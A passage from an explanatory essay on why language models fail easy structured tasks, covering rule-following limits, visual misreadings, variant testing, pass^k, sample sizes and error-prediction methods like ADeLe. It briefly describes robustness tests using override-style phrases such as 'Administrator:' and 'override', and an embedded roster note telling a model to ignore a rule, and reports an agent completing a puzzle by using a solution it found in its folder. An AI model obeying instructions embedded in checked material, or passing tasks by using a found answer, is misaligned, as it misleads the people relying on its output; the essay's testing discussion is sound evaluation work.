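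The exact limits are uncertain. A month earlier, *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) had estimated that GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct. The newer analysis estimates that only 50% would be correct at about that number of rules. The leading models of late 2026 may do better, but companies often choose small models for this kind of routine work.

The newer study also separates three errors that a single score would combine: losing one's place in the text, making the wrong replacement, and changing a word that no rule mentions. In the first study, at most 16% of GPT-4o mini's failures were wrong replacements in the right place. Most of the others came from skipping lines, repeating them or stopping early.

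Unwanted changes are easy to miss. Among the answers that had unwanted changes but kept their lines intact, 66% had every required replacement correct. A company that checked only the words that were supposed to change would have passed that 66%.

Language models can lose their place even when they only have to copy text. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made exact copies of contract passages only 56% of the time. In another, Qwen3.5 had to copy a string of 300 identical characters and wrote 79,984 of them in one case and 224 in a second.

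The formula for accumulated errors also applies to following rules. Kutomanov's earlier paper describes a test of five models in which almost no answer obeyed all the rules once there were 80 of them. A model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would have high average compliance but would obey all 80 rules in less than 2% of its answers.

### Clocks and the limits of reasoning about pictures

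A model that accepts images typically divides each image into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers, which it processes together with the text tokens. This process can lose or distort details that people notice at once, such as which of two clock hands is longer.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that the best model got 50.1% right on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, while people got 90.1%. Any leading model can explain the simple rules for telling the time, so the difficulty is probably in seeing where the hands are. The box-searching game from the NeuroCognition tests supports this explanation, since most of the models that played it almost perfectly as text failed when they saw it as a picture.

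Extra reasoning helps less with such errors. If a misread picture always leads to a wrong answer, then:

accuracy = chance of reading the picture correctly × chance of reasoning correctly from it

If a model reads 60% of pictures correctly and reasons correctly from 90% of those, its accuracy is 54%. Perfect reasoning would raise it only to 60%, while reading 90% of the pictures correctly would raise it to 81% with no improvement in reasoning.

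Reasoning can still catch a misreading that doesn't fit the rest of the picture. At 3:10, the minute hand points exactly at the 2 and the hour hand is just past the 3. A model that mixes up the two hands will read the time as about 2:16. Reasoning could expose this error, because at 2:16 the hour hand should be about a quarter of the way from 2 to 3, but it is exactly on the 2. If the model instead places the minute hand one mark too far along and reads 3:11, reasoning is unlikely to catch the mistake, because the hour hand is only half a degree from where it should be at that time.

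Voting has the same weakness because it corrects only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If the model misreads the picture the same way every time, the wrong answer will win the vote. Enlarging part of the picture is more promising because it gives the model new information.

### The jigsaw trials

Solving jigsaw puzzles involves both reading a picture and following a long procedure. In *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles* (July 2026), the screenwriter John August described several days of informal attempts to get leading models to solve them.

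August first photographed the pieces of a real puzzle and asked Codex, running GPT-5.5, to find five that fit together. Its plan was sensible, but all the matches it proposed were wrong, and some were physically impossible. Clearer photographs gave better outlines but no better matches. Claude Fable suggested storing each edge as a curve and looking for pairs of curves that coincide. The method is sound, but most of its matches were wrong too. On a 100-piece puzzle, Claude isolated the pieces perfectly but couldn't reliably find their corners.

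August then tried digital puzzles, which need no photographs. Codex solved the first, which had 36 pieces, on its first attempt. It also completed the second but, when asked, reported that it had found the solution in the same folder. The third was a bullseye, and Codex put sockets next to sockets and the green centre off to one side. After August told it that the green circle belonged in the middle, it correctly described the order of the coloured rings and drew the finished picture. Even with that picture as a guide, its assembly got worse towards the edges.

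These are one person's trials on a few puzzles, and they don't show whether the models failed because of poor vision or because of faults in the programs they wrote to trace and match the pieces. A more systematic 2025 study, which August cites, used 1,100 images cut into pieces. The best models restored the right order 30% of the time, compared with more than 90% for people.

August suspects that nobody has trained these models on jigsaws, and another study he cites supports that explanation. The models in that study initially performed close to random guessing on the simplest puzzles. After training on jigsaws, they became almost perfect, handled more complex arrangements they had not seen, and in some cases improved on other visual tasks.

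## Testing the task itself with variants and repeated runs

Someone who knows the common causes of error can guess where a model might go wrong on a task, but they have to run the model on the task to find out how often it does.

Suppose a company wants a model to check 10,000 staff rosters a month for anyone given two shifts in a row. Each roster covers a week, with a morning, an evening and a night shift every day. The company is considering a model because managers send their rosters as spreadsheets, emails and photographs. If every roster came in the same table, a few lines of ordinary code would be enough. The model has to reply with the name of everyone who has two shifts in a row, or with "none".

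One roster might begin like this:

| | Morning | Evening | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tom, Priya | Ana, Lee | Sam, Joy |
| Tuesday | Joy, Priya | Tom, Lee | Sam, Ana |

Joy works on Monday night and again on Tuesday morning, so the right answer is "Joy".

### Writing variants

One correct answer doesn't show that the model will catch the same problem in a roster that looks different. The company therefore needs variant families, groups of closely related versions of one question that call for the same skill. Joy's roster could produce these:

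| What changes | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Joy becomes Krzysztof | Krzysztof |
| Numbers | Each shift has eight people instead of two | Joy |
| Order | The roster lists Tuesday above Monday | Joy |
| Format | An email describes the shifts in sentences | Joy |
| Irrelevant detail | A note says that Lee wants Friday off | Joy |
| The answer | Joy and Lee swap shifts on Tuesday | None |

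The last change guards against a model that finds a culprit in every roster. Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* describes two reasoning models that missed such a change in a well-known riddle, where a man has to get a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. Salesforce changed the boat to hold all three, so one trip was enough, but both models still gave the traditional seven-step solution.

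*Alice in Wonderland* (2024), one of two studies from that year that made this kind of testing well known, used one short question that gives the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, so if she has six sisters, her brother has seven. The best models at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, often got this wrong, and their accuracy varied widely when only the numbers changed. Control questions of a similar form ruled out trouble with reading the sentence or the numbers as the cause.

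The other study, GSM-Symbolic, turned grade-school word problems into templates and used them to generate new versions. Accuracy fell by up to 65% when a problem included one added clause that seemed relevant but wasn't, according to Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. Mitchell's example of the small kiwis comes from GSM-Symbolic. Golsefid also cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on a single task. These are the largest effects researchers found, mostly in models that are now old, so they show which changes are worth testing but not how much accuracy a current model will lose.

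Golsefid's own experiment tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini, which are more recent models but not the leading ones of late 2026. It expanded 100 of the problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on into 4,473 tests. Six kinds of change, each applied at five strengths, did not affect the correct answer: rewording, typing errors, layout, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. A seventh kind made the problem unanswerable, so the correct response was to say so.

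The stronger models handled rewording, typos and layout changes well. GPT-4o mini failed on some kinds of added context that Gemini handled easily. All four models had serious trouble with conflicting instructions. They also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer anyway. They were much better at detecting missing essential information.

The result for conflicting instructions is debatable, because the strongest versions used phrases like "Administrator:" and "override", and a model that obeys may be treating them as a genuine order. The roster company's case is clearer. A note in a manager's roster such as "ignore the rest rule this week" is part of the material to check, so the model should still name Joy. The company should test a few rosters with notes like this, and a few with a missing day or an impossible date.

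Golsefid also reports a "collapse point" for each kind of change, the lowest strength at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on unchanged problems. This helps compare models but is much too lenient for the company, because a model that gets 99% of ordinary rosters right would count as collapsed only once its accuracy fell below about 79%.

### Changing the form of the answer

The format of the reply can also matter. Companies often ask models for JSON, a format of labelled fields that other software can read. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared JSON with ordinary step-by-step answers on four models.

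On grade-school word problems, JSON changed accuracy by at most four percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was again unaffected, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. Haiku's loss came largely from answers that were cut off at the length limit, but GPT-4o mini lost just as much when its limit was four times as high.

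In one of Fan's tests, which is close to a simple structured task, the model tracks seven objects through a series of swaps. JSON changed the accuracy of three models by only one point, but GPT-4o mini, which had scored about 90%, lost 24 points. This was a single run of 100 problems, but a loss that large is unlikely to be chance. A small model may therefore do an easy task well in a chat window but badly inside a company's software that uses JSON.

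Fan's remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary text before filling in the fields. This recovered about 80% of what Haiku had lost on the hard mathematics and 87% of what GPT-4o mini had lost. The amount of structure also matters. Fan's JSON prompt demanded a long list of fields. In a lighter setting that required only valid JSON, GPT-4o mini lost nine points, a difference that could be due to chance. When Fan forced the model to reply by filling in a program's inputs directly, it wrote no reasoning and got 10% right, compared with 60% in free text.

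So the company should test the model with the prompt, settings and reply format it will use. Even if the software needs only a name, the model should have room to work through the shifts before giving it.

### Running the same roster more than once

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same roster can get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. Researchers describe this with two measures:

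- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents in simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work that has to go right every time. The older measure, pass@k, suits tasks like programming, where someone can make several attempts and keep the one that passes an automatic check. The roster company has no such check, so it can't tell which of four answers is right.

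When every roster has the same chance p of a right answer, and the attempts are independent, the formulas are short:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A model with a 97% success rate then has these scores:

| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 99.9999% | 88.5% |
| 16 | almost exactly 100% | 61.4% |

But some rosters are usually harder than others, so errors cluster on the same inputs. Three models could all average 97% on 1,000 rosters and still behave very differently:

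| Model | Where its errors fall | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every roster has a 3% chance of error | 99.9999% | 88.5% |
| B | It gets 60 rosters right half the time and the rest always | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| C | It gets 30 rosters wrong every time and the rest always right | 97% | 97% |

Model C has the best pass^4, but asking it again never helps. If the company took the majority of three answers, model A's error rate would fall from 3% to about 0.3%, while model C's would stay at 3%. But if the 30 rosters model C gets wrong have a feature in common, the company could send rosters with that feature to a person.

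Real results tend to fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run and 25% on all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 2% of them eight times in a row, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each roster n times and counts the c correct answers. The unbiased estimate for that roster is:

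pass^k = (number of ways to choose k of the c correct runs) ÷ (number of ways to choose k of all n runs)

If the model gets a roster right in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them contain only correct answers. The estimate is 5/15, or 33%. The tester then averages these estimates over all the rosters. Calculating (5/6)⁴ instead gives 48%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

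Repeated runs also help compare two prompts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) classifies each task by whether the agent solves it on every run, then looks at which tasks change category between two settings. Suppose that with a new prompt, 12 rosters become reliable and three stop being reliable. If the prompt made no difference, each of those 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would then happen about 3.5% of the time, so the new prompt is probably better. (This is McNemar's test.) Comparing only the two overall scores would miss the three rosters that got worse.

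### Ten versions of each instruction

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model succeeds on every prompt in a family of ten related prompts. They built the families from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. To create the variants, they reworded the original prompts, added a harmless extra requirement, or changed the requirement or the task.

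GPT-5 met the requirements of 95.9% of the original prompts, but it met them across all ten versions for about 78% of prompts, a relative drop of 18.3%. This was the best result among 46 models. The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, dropped by 61.8%.

Sensitivity to wording explains only part of this. Some of the new versions were probably harder, since "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words", which is easier to miss. More prompts also mean more chances to fail. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each of ten prompts, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that, which suggests its failures were concentrated in certain families of prompts.

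The models' ranking also changed. Gemma 3 27B came 17th on the original prompts and 7th on the families, so a buyer who needs consistency could choose the wrong model by looking only at average accuracy.

Dong and colleagues used a language model to write the variants, which is quick but can produce faulty questions. They built an automatic checker to find these, and it caught 898 of 900 prompts with deliberate mistakes. The roster company can avoid most of this problem by generating its rosters with an ordinary program, because the program can work out the right answers at the same time.

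### *Humanity's First Exam*

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, released on 24 November 2026, combines variants with repeated runs. Kelly and colleagues began with popular social media posts about models making elementary errors. They assembled a trial set of 500 prompts and identified 23 narrow skills that the prompts required, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. Then they wrote new questions, each meant to test a single skill, so that they could trace a failure to that skill.

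Each question in Humanity's First Exam had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. Five models also tried each question four times, and at least one of those attempts had to be wrong. 321 questions met these conditions. The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the skills. Each family contains an original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout but keep its logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

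Eighteen models tried every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it makes four attempts at each of a family's four prompts.

The top five models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, despite getting 96% to 98% right on a single try. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on family pass^4. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the stricter measure, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

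The errors of the best models must be concentrated in some of the families, because scattered errors would cause a much bigger drop than the one from about 97% to 85.8%. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each of 16 answers right would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. For Astra, independent errors would give 70% instead of 92.4%.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%). If the visual mistakes all came from those prompts, a prompt with an image produced at least 1.9 times as many errors on average as one without. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols.

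The roster company should therefore report results for photographed rosters separately. If a fifth of its rosters are photographs, an average of 97% could mean 99% on typed rosters and 89% on photographed ones.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish between competence, what a person knows how to do, and performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly still knows how to add. Kelly and colleagues apply this distinction to models, asking whether they fail easy tasks because they lack the ability or because they don't use it consistently.

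Kelly and colleagues' results mostly point to inconsistency, at least for the best models. The top five all scored 100% on family pass@4, a looser measure that counts a family as solved if the model solves it at least once. The weaker models in the 12-model comparison they highlight scored at least 98.5%.

A model can get a high pass@k by guessing, because each attempt is another chance to be right. If the company asked only whether a roster breaks the rule, a model that answered yes or no at random would have a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%. Asking for the name makes a lucky guess much less likely. Variants also help, because a model that relies on a shortcut can answer one version of a question correctly every time and still get the next version wrong.

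The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* was partly about the distinction between competence and performance, since its critics argued that the models could solve the puzzles but ran out of room to write the answers. Performance matters most to someone who relies on the output, but competence affects what to try next. If a model gets a roster right in four of six runs, more reasoning or a majority vote may help. If it fails all six, the task probably needs a clearer picture, a different prompt or a person.

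### How many rosters to test

Variants are good for finding weaknesses, but the company makes them up, so they can't show how often the model will fail on real rosters. To measure that, the company needs a random sample of real rosters and reliable answers for them, for example from two people who check each roster separately.

Suppose the model checks n such rosters without a single mistake. If its true error rate is e, the chance of a clean result like this is (1 − e)ⁿ. A cautious tester looks for the error rate that would make a clean result fairly surprising, with a chance of only 5%:

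(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − e) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small error rates, log(1 − e) is very close to −e, so:

e ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. For the company's 10,000 rosters a month, it works out as follows:

| Rosters tested without error | Upper bound on the error rate | Possible errors a month |
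|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Even thirty correct answers in a row in a demonstration are compatible with up to a thousand errors a month. If the test finds mistakes, the 3 in the calculation rises to about 4.7 for one mistake, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. Two mistakes in 1,000 rosters would therefore give an upper bound of 0.63%, or 63 errors a month.

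Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter. Suppose 5% of the rosters, 500 a month, give someone two shifts in a row. A model that always answered "none" would be right 95% of the time but miss all 500. A random sample of 1,000 rosters would contain only about 50 that break the rule. If the model caught all 50, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be 3/50, or 6%, which is 30 missed cases a month.

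To lower that bound to 1%, or five missed cases a month, the company would need 300 rosters that break the rule. It could find them by checking about 6,000 rosters, or create them by swapping names in real ones. Creating them takes less work, but the created cases may be easier to spot than the mistakes managers make. The company also needs a bound for false alarms. If the model flagged nobody in 300 rosters that follow the rule, that bound would also be 1%, or up to 95 false alarms a month among the other 9,500.

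Repeated runs don't count as extra rosters. Suppose the company runs 100 rosters ten times each and gets 1,000 correct answers. If the model's errors cluster completely, like model C's, the company learns no more from ten runs of a roster than from one, and the bound on the error rate is 3%, not 0.3%. Variants of the same roster raise the same problem.

Kelly and colleagues allow for this when they calculate the uncertainty in their scores. They draw whole families at random from the 136, with some families appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the score. They repeat this 10,000 times to see how much the score depends on which families were in the test.

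The final sample should also be new to the people who designed the prompt. If they try ten prompts on the same 300 rosters and keep the best, some of that prompt's advantage will be luck. The rule of three applies only to a sample that wasn't used to choose the prompt.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Published tests of easy tasks rarely use random samples of questions. Researchers look for questions that models get wrong, since a test that every model passes can't show differences between them. These questions help find weaknesses, but the scores exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

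The effect depends on how strict the selection is. Each question in *Humanity's First Exam* was developed from one that had caused at least one error in 20 attempts. A question that models fail one time in a thousand has about a 2% chance of causing an error in 20 independent attempts, compared with 64% for a question they fail one time in twenty. The selection therefore removes most of the questions that models almost never get wrong, and those may be most of what people ask.

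The test may also favour newer models slightly. Kelly and colleagues selected the questions in May and June 2026 using models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the test over-represents what those models found hard. Later models have different weaknesses, so some of the progress that Google reports over the following six months could come from this selection, though probably not most of it. Google is now asking the public for everyday questions that current models get wrong, so future versions of the test will have the same bias.

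Humanity's Last Exam, a harder, expert-level test, also excluded every question that the models of the time could answer, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. This partly explains the low early scores. Gemini 3 has since scored 48.4%.

The roster company could make the same mistake. Suppose its model gets 30 of 1,000 rosters wrong, and the company gives those 30 to a newer model, which gets 29 right. If the old model's errors were scattered like model A's, it would also get about 29 of the 30 right on a second try, so the result wouldn't show that the newer model is better. A fair comparison would give both models the same fresh rosters, or at least run the old model again on the 30.

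Salesforce's benchmark, SIMPLE, also defines "easy" loosely. It contains 225 reasoning questions that people find fairly easy but models still get wrong. Salesforce counts a question as easy if it expects at least 10% of high school pupils to solve it with pen, paper and an hour. Salesforce says most of the questions are simpler than that, but a puzzle that 85% of pupils fail would still qualify, and a model that failed it would not be failing at something most adults can do.

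### Unequal conditions for people and models

Comparisons with people can mislead even when the questions are easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly. On a single attempt, the raters averaged 90.8% and the best models scored higher, although the test's questions were chosen because models had failed them.

Kelly and colleagues' test gives good evidence that models are inconsistent on easy questions, but much weaker evidence that they are less reliable than people, even on the stricter measure. The 90.8% for people is based on single attempts, and a fair comparison would use how often a person gets all 16 answers in a family right. At 90.8% per answer with independent errors, that would happen only 21% of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because people's errors probably cluster too, and someone who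 understood a question once would tend to get it right again.

Scores also depend on time and tools. SIMPLE's definition of easy allows pupils an hour and unlimited paper, but a model that must reply immediately gets neither. The software around a model can matter even more. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, using software adapted to OpenAI's models. With the benchmark's standard software, the same model scored 62.7%.

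Fair conditions depend on the question. A researcher comparing the abilities of people and models should give both the same instructions, time and tools. The roster company wants to know whether the model would do better than its current staff, so each should work under its usual conditions. The test should let a clerk phone a manager about a blurred photograph if the clerk can normally do so, and let the model enlarge the photograph if it will be able to do that in use. Both should check the same rosters, the clerk on an ordinary working day, because people who know they are taking a test may be more careful than usual.

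## Predicting which inputs a model will get wrong

By testing a random sample, the roster company can learn that its model gets 97% of rosters right, but not which 300 of next month's 10,000 it will get wrong. Researchers have tried to predict mistakes by using a separate program and by asking the model itself. Both methods work to some extent on mixes of easy and hard questions, but there is little evidence that either can pick out rare failures on an easy task.

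### Why an average says little about one item

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, note that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. That average can't be used to work out the model's chance of solving a particular problem, because it gives the same 79.8% chance for the easiest problem and the hardest. An average also depends on which questions the benchmark contains. One of DeepSeek's smaller models got 90.5% on GSM-8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning.

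A better predictor gives each item its own probability of success. Researchers judge such predictions in two ways:

- Discrimination is how well the predictor separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC. Take one item that the model got right and one that it got wrong, both at random. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the first a higher probability (a tie counts as half). Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.
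- Calibration is whether the probabilities match what happens. If a model gets 76% right among items with a predicted 80% chance, the error there is four percentage points. Averaging such gaps over all the predictions gives the calibration error.

Predicting a 97% chance of being right for every roster would be perfectly calibrated if 97% were right. But these predictions would have an AUROC of 0.5, so they would be useless for finding the mistakes.

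### How ADeLe works

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe, rates what a question demands and what a model can do on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or picking out relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. ADeLe also scores how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75 out of 100 for a question with four options.

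Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, one in a thousand at level 4, and so on. A simple structured task should therefore be at level 0 or 1 on every scale, but the levels don't always follow this rule. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, yet most five-year-olds get it right.

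GPT-4o rates the questions using a written description of each level with three examples. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of them, and GPT-4o's ratings mostly matched their consensus.

To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers group questions by their level on that scale, leaving out any question that demands more on another scale. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the share of questions the model gets right at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half the questions at that level right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. A model with an ability of 4 is therefore unreliable on level 4 questions.

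The preprint of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), illustrates the comparison with an invented model that has just four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2. The question it faces has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. A standard formula turns each gap into a chance of success:

chance on one scale = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Gap | Chance on this scale alone |
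|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

The researchers predict that the model will fail because its second ability is too low for the question. The comparison also suggests that lowering the second demand from 4 to 1 would change the outcome, by raising the chance of success on that scale to 73%.

It is less clear how to combine the four chances into one. If the model had to meet every demand and the chances were independent, multiplying them would give 7%. In their paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues instead try several averages, including the geometric mean, which here is the fourth root of that product. It gives 52%, because the three demands the model meets easily make up for the one it doesn't. On real questions, the geometric mean separated successes from failures fairly well, with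 an AUROC of 0.74, but its probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average.

ADeLe's main predictor therefore learns the combination from results. It is an assessor, a separate program that estimates in advance whether a model will get an input right. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree might first check whether a question needs level 4 logical reasoning, then whether it is multiple choice. Each model gets its own forest, trained on that model's successes and failures.

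### How well the predictions work

Zhou and colleagues tested ADeLe on 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek whose overall accuracy ranged from 10% to 84%. They compared the ADeLe assessor with two others that make predictions from the text of the question. One is a small Llama model fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success. The other uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

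In this table, the first figure is the AUROC and the second is the calibration error in percentage points. Both are averages that give more weight to more accurate models.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.839 / 1.1 | 0.810 / 2.2 | 0.747 / 3.7 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 / 4.3 | 0.788 / 7.5 | 0.692 / 12.1 |
| Embeddings | 0.805 / 3.2 | 0.740 / 4.7 | 0.480 / 11.4 |

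On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama separates successes from failures as well as ADeLe does, but its probabilities are less accurate. ADeLe's advantage grows when the questions come from a task or benchmark that was not in the assessor's training data. Once the ratings exist, training ADeLe takes about four seconds per model on an ordinary processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

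Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a blog post about the research, gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be a misreading of GPT-4o's AUROC, which was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. An AUROC isn't the percentage of predictions that are correct, and that percentage can be misleading anyway. Always predicting that the roster model would be right would be correct 97% of the time but would find none of its mistakes.

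Suppose an assessor for the roster company had an AUROC of 0.84, and its risk scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width. The 20% of rosters with the highest risk scores would then contain about 210 of the month's 300 mistakes. With an AUROC of 0.75 they would contain about 160, and a random 20% would contain about 60.

ADeLe's ratings are unlikely to work that well for the company, because its rosters are all much alike. GPT-4o got 98.9% right on one of the 20 benchmarks (date arithmetic) and 27.2% on another (chemistry). An assessor can therefore score well largely by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. The embeddings assessor probably did this, since it did worse than guessing on benchmarks it had never seen. ADeLe relies less on recognising the benchmark, but separating chemistry problems from date arithmetic is still much easier than separating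 one roster from another.

### What the exam benchmarks demand

The same ratings also show what professional and academic exams require of a model. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions' levels on that scale have a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. Such a benchmark can show how far a model's ability extends.

Their set of questions from the GRE and the GMAT, the business school admission test, rates low on every demand scale and isn't sensitive to any of them. GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, which shows that it can meet low demands but not where its limits are.

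By Zhou and colleagues' measure, the LSAT, used for admission to American law schools, is sensitive to everyday knowledge and knowledge of the social sciences, but not to the analytical reasoning, logical reasoning and reading comprehension it is meant to test. Its questions may still need logical reasoning, but at a fairly constant level, so a model's score is weak evidence of how the model would do on questions that need more or less. The SAT, used for college admission, is sensitive only to how unusual its questions are.

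These verdicts depend on where the researchers set the thresholds and on GPT-4o's ratings. None of the 20 benchmarks measured everything it claimed to and nothing else. This fits Bean and colleagues' finding that benchmarks often lack evidence of construct validity.

### Old models and easy items

On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell more for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, than for others. It fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make strong models fail. All the models in the study were released by early 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 would fail even fewer of those questions. ADeLe also covers only text, so it can't predict the visual mistakes behind most of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*.

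Failures on easy items are harder to predict. An assessor that has learned to associate failure with high demands will give items with low demands a high chance of success, so it will miss the failures that do occur on them. People are also least prepared for these failures, which researchers call difficulty discordance when the model solves much harder items.

A model can still fail on items that a well-calibrated assessor rates as likely successes. The assessor gave o1 at least a 90% chance of success on 8,926 of the 16,108 items. If o1 got 96% of those right, the predictions would be well calibrated, but o1 would still fail on about 360 of those items.

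Zhou and colleagues had little chance to study very easy items, because they left out benchmarks on which models like GPT-4 scored above 75%, and no item in their collection has zero demands on every scale. On some scales, the curves for early models start well below 100% even at level 0. The researchers describe this starting point as a kind of base reliability that doesn't depend on what the question demands.

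The scales also miss several known causes of error on simple tasks. The supplement notes that two similar wordings of a question would typically get the same ratings even if a model answers only one correctly. ADeLe therefore can't explain most failures within a variant family. Counting the r's in "barrier" would probably get low ratings, because none of the scales covers how a model splits a word into tokens. The scale for unusual questions might help with cases like Bhatia's nearly solved puzzle, but only if the rater knew that such puzzles were missing from the model's training.

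A company can build an assessor around features of its own task, such as whether a roster is a photograph, how many people it lists and whether the days are in order. But accurate models produce few failures to learn from. A model with a 3% error rate gets only 30 of 1,000 test rosters wrong. Those 30 are enough to show a pattern if 25 of them are photographs, but too few if they are spread over a dozen layouts.

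### Tendencies as well as abilities

A model can also get an easy item wrong because of a habit, such as avoiding risk. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best if the aim is to maximise the average payoff. The arithmetic is simple, but a model that is too cautious will take the $10, and one that is too willing to take risks will choose the 1% chance of $500.

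More ability is almost always better, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a range of acceptable tendency, from a lower limit to an upper one, and multiply two curves:

chance of success ∝ S(tendency − lower limit) × S(upper limit − tendency)

S is the same S-shaped function as in the four-ability example. The first part is small if the tendency is too weak and the second is small if it is too strong. (The full version adjusts the curves so that the chance reaches 100% in the middle of the range.)

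The team wrote easy multiple-choice questions to measure four tendencies: caution about risk, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and willingness to answer without knowing. They pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and found that tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Tendencies and abilities together predicted success better than either alone. Because the researchers induced the tendencies, the results don't show how many ordinary errors come from them. But the car wash question suggests that some do, because a preference for walking short distances misled most of the models that Li and colleagues tested.

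### Whether models can predict their own mistakes

Predicting errors would be simpler if models could flag which of their answers to distrust. Karpathy attributed jaggedness mainly to models' poor knowledge of their own abilities, so there is reason to doubt that they can.

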